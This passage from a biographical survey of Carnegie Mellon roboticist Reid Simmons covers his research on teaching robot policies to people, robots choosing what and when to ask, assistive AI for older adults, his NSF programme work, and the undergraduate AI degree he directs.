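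In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) therefore derived the alternatives from what a person might believe. Their program samples weights that fit the demonstrations seen so far and works out the path a person would expect under each. It then picks the demonstration that would rule out the most beliefs. In a study with 212 participants, this method did not significantly change overall accuracy. It raised accuracy on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83%, and participants reported more mental effort. Introducing the reward features a few at a time had no detectable effect, perhaps because each task had only three.

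The program had probably moved on before some people grasped the basics. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, added tests between lessons. The program keeps a large set of guesses about the weights a learner has in mind. A demonstration or a wrong answer makes some guesses less probable without eliminating them, so the program can revise its estimate when someone who seemed to understand fails a test. After a wrong answer, it shows the correct path, gives a simpler demonstration of the missed point and tests the person again. If the person still gets it wrong, it continues with tests and corrections until they succeed.

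The researchers compared three versions of the course, with 68 participants in each and the same median number of demonstrations and tests. They measured regret, which is how much less reward a participant's predicted path earned than the robot's best path. Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone and 0.24 with the full course, a reduction of 43%. The third version, which had tests and corrections but no remedial lessons, averaged 0.29, not significantly different from either. Most of the gain came from the harder of the two tasks, in which the agent had to decide whether a skateboard was worth fetching.

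People who took the full course did not rate their own understanding higher than the others did. This is a problem for evaluations that rely on asking users whether an explanation was clear.

### How far the teaching results carry

Lee's participants took their tests right after the lessons. Narayan (2025) reused those lessons in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a project Admoni co-supervised, and tested people again 24 to 36 hours later. Some participants had to explain their predictions, and others also had to find the error in a wrong path. Both groups improved slightly by the second test, while the control group got slightly worse. But only 30 people returned, and the differences were not statistically significant.

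Of the 25 people who gave written explanations, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and costs, and only two mainly copied what they had seen. This supports the assumption that people learn by something like inverse reinforcement learning. However, Lee and colleagues had warned in 2021 that naming the reward features in a tutorial may encourage people to think this way.

A more serious limit is that the tasks were small. Each grid had three reward features, which participants knew, and the robot maximised its reward perfectly. A large neural network that controls a robot has no ready-made list of features. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) cites an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, as a robot policy. To write Lee's inequality for such a system, someone would have to guess which features its behaviour depends on. A teacher could still show people examples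 and test their predictions, but could no longer calculate which example to show next.

### Choosing what to ask

Simmons and Admoni also worked on robots that learn from human teachers. A robot can ask a person to demonstrate a movement, choose between two that it proposes, correct one, or say whether one is good enough. Most earlier systems asked only one kind of question, or several kinds in a fixed order. In *INQUIRE* (2022), Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues had the robot choose both the kind of question and its content.

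The program keeps many candidate sets of reward weights. For each question it could ask, it predicts how a teacher with each set of weights would probably answer, and calculates how far the answer would narrow the candidates. A question that splits the candidates evenly is valuable, but one that would get the same answer under every candidate would not narrow them at all. The program asks the question expected to narrow them most and updates the weights after each answer.

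Designers can also set a cost for each kind of question. In the tests, a demonstration cost 20, a correction 15, a choice between two movements 10 and a yes-or-no judgement 5. The program divides the expected information by the logarithm of the cost, so a demonstration needs only about 1.9 times as much expected information as a yes-or-no judgement to be preferred, despite costing four times as much.

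The researchers tested the program on four simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and arranging a pizza. When all questions were treated as equally demanding, the program usually asked for one demonstration and then mostly for choices between two movements. In a task without demonstrations, it asked for corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions, then switched to choices. On average it learned more accurate rewards than systems that used one kind of question or a fixed order. Its advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same situation, because a second demonstration there adds little to the first.

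The teacher in these tests was a program that answered almost perfectly. Fitzgerald and colleagues pointed out that human mistakes would do more harm with some questions than with others. If a person says yes by mistake, the robot receives the opposite of the intended answer, but a clumsy demonstration may still complete the task. Callaghan continued the work on combining kinds of teaching in a master's thesis, *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (2023), with Simmons on the committee.

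### Knowing when to ask

A robot also has to decide when to interrupt someone for help. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in robots that learn by imitating an expert, who may later change how they do the task. A common method is to train several copies of the robot's policy and have the robot ask for help when they disagree. But if the expert switches from straight strokes to zigzags, all the copies may still agree on a straight stroke, so the robot doesn't ask.

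Michelle Zhao's method, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around each action the robot predicts. Whenever the expert supplies an action, the program checks whether it falls inside and adjusts the distance q from the prediction to the edge of the interval:

new q = old q + (γ / p) · (miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, α is the accepted rate of misses, γ sets the size of the adjustment, and p is the probability of receiving feedback at that moment. Without feedback, q stays the same. If α is 0.1, a miss widens the interval nine times as much as a hit narrows it, so q settles where about one action in ten falls outside. Dividing by p gives rarer feedback more weight. When the interval grows past a threshold, the robot asks for help.

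Over a long enough run, the share of expert actions outside the interval is mathematically guaranteed to approach α, even if the expert changes strategy. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that real robot tasks are short, and their program resets the interval at the start of each run. They also assumed that the person always answers when asked. The guarantee applies to the interval rather than the quality of the robot's action, so a robot could meet the target with intervals too wide to be useful.

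In a simulated cup-placing task, the expert changed the target partway through. The share of steps on which the expert intervened immediately rose from about 20% to about 60%, compared with about 30% for the method based on disagreement, and the robot adapted to the new target faster. When the expert did not change the target, the methods performed about equally well. The researchers then had a real arm wipe a marker line off a whiteboard. The expert gave 50 demonstrations with straight strokes and later switched to zigzags. The robot then asked for more help, and after retraining, its zigzag looked more distinct than those of two of the three rival methods.

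This experiment partly resolves the doubt about large learned policies. A neural network controlled the arm directly from camera images, and ConformalDAgger needed only the network's predictions and the expert's actions, not a list of reward features. However, the expert had to be able to take over whenever the robot asked, which is a lot to expect of many people who might want a robot's help at home.

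### AI-CARING and help at home

Simmons's work on assistance for older adults is part of the National AI Institute for Collaborative Assistance and Responsive Interaction for Networked Groups (AI-CARING), one of the US National Science Foundation's AI institutes. He is a faculty researcher there and wrote a 2024 overview of the institute with Sonia Chernova, Elizabeth Mynatt, Agata Rozga and Holly Yanco. According to AI-CARING's *News*, the institute has members at Georgia Tech, Northeastern University, the University of Massachusetts Lowell and Carnegie Mellon, and the robot maker Hello Robot is an industry partner.

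Simmons's Carnegie Mellon University profile on the institute's website describes his interest in personal guidance, especially for older adults with cognitive difficulties. In one project, an AI agent learns how a person usually prepares a meal, watches for signs that they are stuck and gives a gentle prompt. In another, the agent coaches the person through exercises in an encouraging or firm tone, depending on their preferences and fatigue. In both, the agent must read faces, gaze and posture, for instance to tell whether someone is in pain or has lost interest. Simmons also wants such agents to weigh conflicting social norms, for example when protecting people from harming themselves would violate their privacy.

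Roshni Kaushik and Simmons studied robots' tone. In 2022 they reported that a robot's emotional behaviour improved people's learning in a sorting game. Their 2024 study, *Effects of Feedback Styles on Performance and Preference for an Exercise Coach*, examined both outcomes. Measuring them separately makes sense because the style people like best may not help them most. Lee's participants, for example, had learned more without feeling that they understood more. People may also soon stop exercising if they dislike the coach, and some visitors had disliked the receptionist Valerie for her curt replies.

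Using these methods in homes also raises problems that an online grid can't reproduce. A person making dinner may be tired, ignore the robot's question or want something different from yesterday, and an hour-long study will miss much of this. Carnegie Mellon researchers have begun to take assistive robots to the people who might use them. Lindahl (2026) described a trial at a retirement community a few miles from the university, where a robotic arm scratched residents' arms, announced changes in its speed and pressure, and took spoken corrections, such as one resident's comment that its touch was too light.

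Simmons has also begun to use large language models as a source of everyday knowledge. With Feiyu Zhu, he combined one with a cognitive architecture, a program built on a theory of how the mind works. The language model supplies the initial knowledge, and the architecture learns which parts are useful for a task. People can then correct mistakes or add their own preferences. In 2025, Zhu, Jean Oh and Simmons worked on using general knowledge to reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs when it learns by copying.

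Other papers from 2025 return to what people and robots believe about each other. Patrick Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni wrote about second-order theory of mind for human teachers and robot learners. This is reasoning about what another person or machine believes about one's own beliefs. Nina Moorman, Zhao, Simmons and others proposed using language models to reconcile a person's picture of the robot with the robot's picture of the person, so that either can be corrected.

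## Teaching, public service and public statements about AI (to December 2026)

Shortly before his work on robots that explain themselves, Simmons helped decide which robotics research the US government would fund. Around the end of 2015 he took leave from Carnegie Mellon to serve as a programme director in the computer science directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF). Spice (2018), in *Carnegie Mellon Launches Undergraduate Degree in Artificial Intelligence*, reported in May 2018 that he was completing two and a half years there and was the lead for the National Robotics Initiative.

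### Funding robots that work with people

The NSF and other federal agencies had launched the initiative in 2011 to speed up the development of "corobots", which work beside or in cooperation with people. In its first five rounds they made 310 awards, worth about $241 million, to 490 researchers at 152 institutions. Four of those rounds came before Simmons arrived. In autumn 2016, while he was there, the agencies announced a second phase that extended the idea to teams of robots and people. They also asked for robots that users could customise and for shared infrastructure to help newcomers enter the field.

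Simmons started another programme, Smart and Autonomous Systems, whose first call for proposals appeared in 2016. The National Science Foundation's *Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS)* (2016) names him first among its five programme directors. The agency expected to spend about $16.5 million on 25 to 40 projects. It wanted machines that could work for long periods with little or no supervision, and it ruled out research on software without a physical body. Its examples included a car that recognises when conditions are unfit for self-driving and a drone that turns off its camera when it points into a private home.

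Much of the call matches Simmons's own research. It covered machines that anticipate failures, diagnose their own problems and recover from them, as he had wanted the Ambler and Nomad to do. It also covered machines that explain themselves and ask for help, which he later studied with Sukkerd and Zhao. The section on ethics went beyond anything he had built. Systems were expected to recognise when moral imperatives conflict and "correctly apply ethical decision making", but the call did not specify what would make a decision correct. The drone in the example only has to follow a privacy rule, which is easier than deciding whether to look through a window to find an injured person.

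### Did the money bring new people together?

While at the NSF, Simmons studied the initiative's first five years with Daniel Hicks, a science policy fellow. In *The National Robotics Initiative*, Hicks and Simmons (2019) thought it too early to judge the programme by citation counts or its effects on society, so they looked at how it had changed the researchers' habits. They compared 958 publications that came out of the awards with the same researchers' other work.

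They found 143 pairs of funded researchers who had published together under the initiative. Of these, 31 pairs (22%) were new collaborations, meaning the two had never before published together or shared an institution on a joint paper. In 26 awards, more than a quarter of the citations were to a single field outside traditional robotics, such as medicine or neuroscience.

Hicks and Simmons then estimated whether the funding made researchers more likely to publish outside robotics. For each of nine fields, they fitted this model:

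log-odds(paper i is in the field) = b_year + b_j + e_j · f_i

Here b_year accounts for the year of publication, and b_j is author j's usual tendency to publish in the field. Because f_i is 1 if the initiative funded the paper and 0 if not, e_j is the effect of the funding on author j. The estimated effect was positive for many authors and largest in psychology and decision science, though the estimates there were extremely uncertain.

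The choice of authors probably inflated these effects. The psychology analysis included only researchers who had already published at least one funded psychology paper. These eight researchers had 52 funded papers in total. Unless some of them shared a psychology paper, the selection rule alone guaranteed that at least 8 of the 52 (15%) were in psychology. Of all 636 papers by these researchers, only 18 (3%) were in psychology.

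The figure for new collaborations does not have this problem, but it is given without an equivalent figure for roboticists with other grants. They form new collaborations too, so 22% might be high or low. Simmons was also assessing a programme that he helped to run, although most of the awards were made before he joined it.

### An undergraduate degree in AI

Simmons was still at the NSF when he became director of Carnegie Mellon's undergraduate major in AI, which he had helped to found. It opened in autumn 2018 as the first such degree programme at a US university. In 1988, the year Simmons arrived at Carnegie Mellon, a student named Jared Leinbach had completed an AI degree there that he designed himself from courses in computer science, psychology, linguistics and philosophy.

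Simmons told High (2018), in *Carnegie Mellon Establishes The First Undergrad Degree In AI*, that the university had considered a regular programme for about four years. Students came to Carnegie Mellon for AI but struggled to put together the right combination of courses. Simmons thought the university might have hesitated because the AI rush of the 1980s had petered out, and it did not want graduates "with nowhere to go". According to the Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle's *CMU’s Reid Simmons to head first AI major at a U.S. university*, the organisers consulted some major companies before committing, and nearly all said they would hire as many graduates as the university could produce.

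Students apply to the School of Computer Science and choose a major at the end of their first year. AI majors get the same grounding in computing and mathematics as computer science majors. Simmons told Spice that the computer science degree teaches methods for a wide variety of tasks, while the AI degree focuses on using complex inputs, such as images, language and huge databases, to make decisions or enhance what people can do.

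*AI degrees on the rise* lists seven required courses in mathematics and statistics, five in computing, three in AI and one in ethics, plus others in areas such as machine learning, perception and human cognition. Simmons told High that the AI subjects include symbolic reasoning, search and planning, so students still learn the kind of methods he used in his thesis.

Simmons wanted the degree's technical courses to cover ethics too, in addition to its single ethics course. In May 2018 he gave two examples in EdScoop's *What the country’s first undergrad program in artificial intelligence will look like*. A machine learning course might have a section on fairness and hidden bias, and a computer vision course might include projects that serve the public good. He spoke of encouraging faculty to do this, so much would depend on the individual teacher.

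His own teaching has been practical as well as theoretical. In spring 2020 he taught an introductory course, *Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, with ten teaching assistants, according to its syllabus (Simmons, 2020). Students in a course on autonomous agents that he teaches with Stephanie Rosenthal used AI to grow vegetables in automated greenhouses. He also supervised other students who built Victor, a robot that plays Scrabble. Carnegie Mellon University quotes a Wall Street Journal article that describes Victor as a mediocre player and a champion trash talker.

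### Growth, and many imitators

The first cohort had 18 students, most of whom had not taken an AI course before joining. By May 2020 the programme had 96 students and was about to award its first two degrees (Spice, 2020, *CMU’s AI Undergraduate Program Will Confer Its First Degrees*). One of the two graduates went to Nuro, which makes self-driving delivery vehicles, and the other founded a company.

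Most of this growth was planned. The university had set a limit of 30 to 35 new students a year, or about 100 in total, so by 2020 the major was almost full. Simmons told High that there were plenty of AI faculty and that the main obstacle to expansion was space, especially dormitory rooms. Blake (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Degree Prioritizes Math Skills*, an article on a trade website, put enrolment at 120 in August 2026 but gave no source. If that figure is right, the major grew by only a quarter in six years. In August 2025, Carnegie Mellon also opened an AI degree at its Qatar campus, where the robot receptionist Hala had worked.

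Other universities expanded much faster. The Star's *Can a major in AI help students in a shaky job market?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reported that five US institutions offered AI majors in 2021 and that there were at least 74 such majors by 2026. Simmons suggested in the article that technology companies would favour graduates of elite institutions with a track record, just as people hiring lawyers distinguish a Harvard law degree from others.

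Computer scientists disagree about whether undergraduates should specialise in AI. In June 2026 Simmons said in The Star's *Want an AI degree?* that the main goal of Carnegie Mellon's AI major was to teach the foundations of AI so that students could "design and build the next generation". In the same article, Lisa Meeden of Swarthmore College, who has worked in AI for 32 years, doubted that so much specialisation is necessary, because computer science has so much else to teach. Carnegie Mellon's degree partly meets this objection, since its students also take the computer science core.

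*Artificial Intelligence*, Carnegie Mellon University's admission page for the major, reports that 97% of the class of 2023 were working or in graduate school six months after graduation, with an average salary of $147,250. Blake gives the same 97% for all undergraduates in the School of Computer Science, so the figure may not be specific to AI majors. The class of 2023 also entered the job market before hiring slowed.

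### Forecasts and public statements

Simmons made most of his public statements about AI in 2018, when reporters asked about the new degree. He acknowledged to EdScoop that the public was worried about AI's future role, and said that AI systems were there "to assist people, not to replace them in any way". In 2021 he said of AI-CARING, the institute for assistive AI, "We're not replacing caregivers; we're augmenting their capabilities." He added that the AI would have to adapt to each person, and even more to the network of people around them.

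These statements describe what Simmons wants AI to do, but others may build it for different purposes. Alexander Litzenberger, the graduate who founded his own company, developed a system that watches a restaurant order being prepared and adds up the bill, which is part of a cashier's job. He told Spice that the company's vision was "to autonomously manage a restaurant".

In the 2018 Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle interview, Simmons said that ten years was "probably too short a time frame for AI to have a radical impact". He thought radical change was a couple of decades away. He expected that within ten years lane-keeping, automatic braking and automated parking would become more common, and self-driving cars would begin to take off. He also predicted that a voice in the ear would help people learn skills such as preparing food, and that reminders would help those with minor cognitive impairments.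 He has since worked on both kinds of assistance.

Eight years later, his estimate of the overall pace looks too cautious, at least for software and education. The Associated Press (2026) reported in August that hiring of entry-level software developers had cooled and that AI agents were doing more of their work. In a poll described in Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026), 47% of US college students said they had thought at least a fair amount about changing their field of study because of AI. By 2026 AI's success was part of the problem for new programmers, whereas the worry about an AI degree in 2018 had been that the technology might fade and leave graduates without jobs.

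In the Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle article, reporter Toby Tabachnick also describes Elon Musk's warnings about superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities, but includes no reply from Simmons. Simmons's quoted remarks are about misuse and teaching ethics. "Almost any technology can be used for good or for ill," he said, adding that people who mean no harm can easily cause it by not paying attention.

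Simmons's interviews described here, from 2018 to 2026, include no quotes from him on catastrophic risk, regulation, a pause in AI development or alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and no mention of him signing an open letter on AI. They therefore don't establish his position on any of these questions.

### Posts and honours

As of late 2026, Simmons directs Carnegie Mellon University's AI major and is a research professor in the Robotics Institute and the Computer Science Department. He is also co-principal investigator and research director of AI-CARING. The university credits him with more than 250 publications and says 25 doctoral and 10 master's students have graduated under him.

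Besides the Newell Medal, Simmons has received a Fulbright award and been elected a Fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He is also a Senior Member of the engineering society IEEE. The university's profile gives no years for these three honours. It also lists a summer faculty fellowship from the US Office of Naval Research in 2022.
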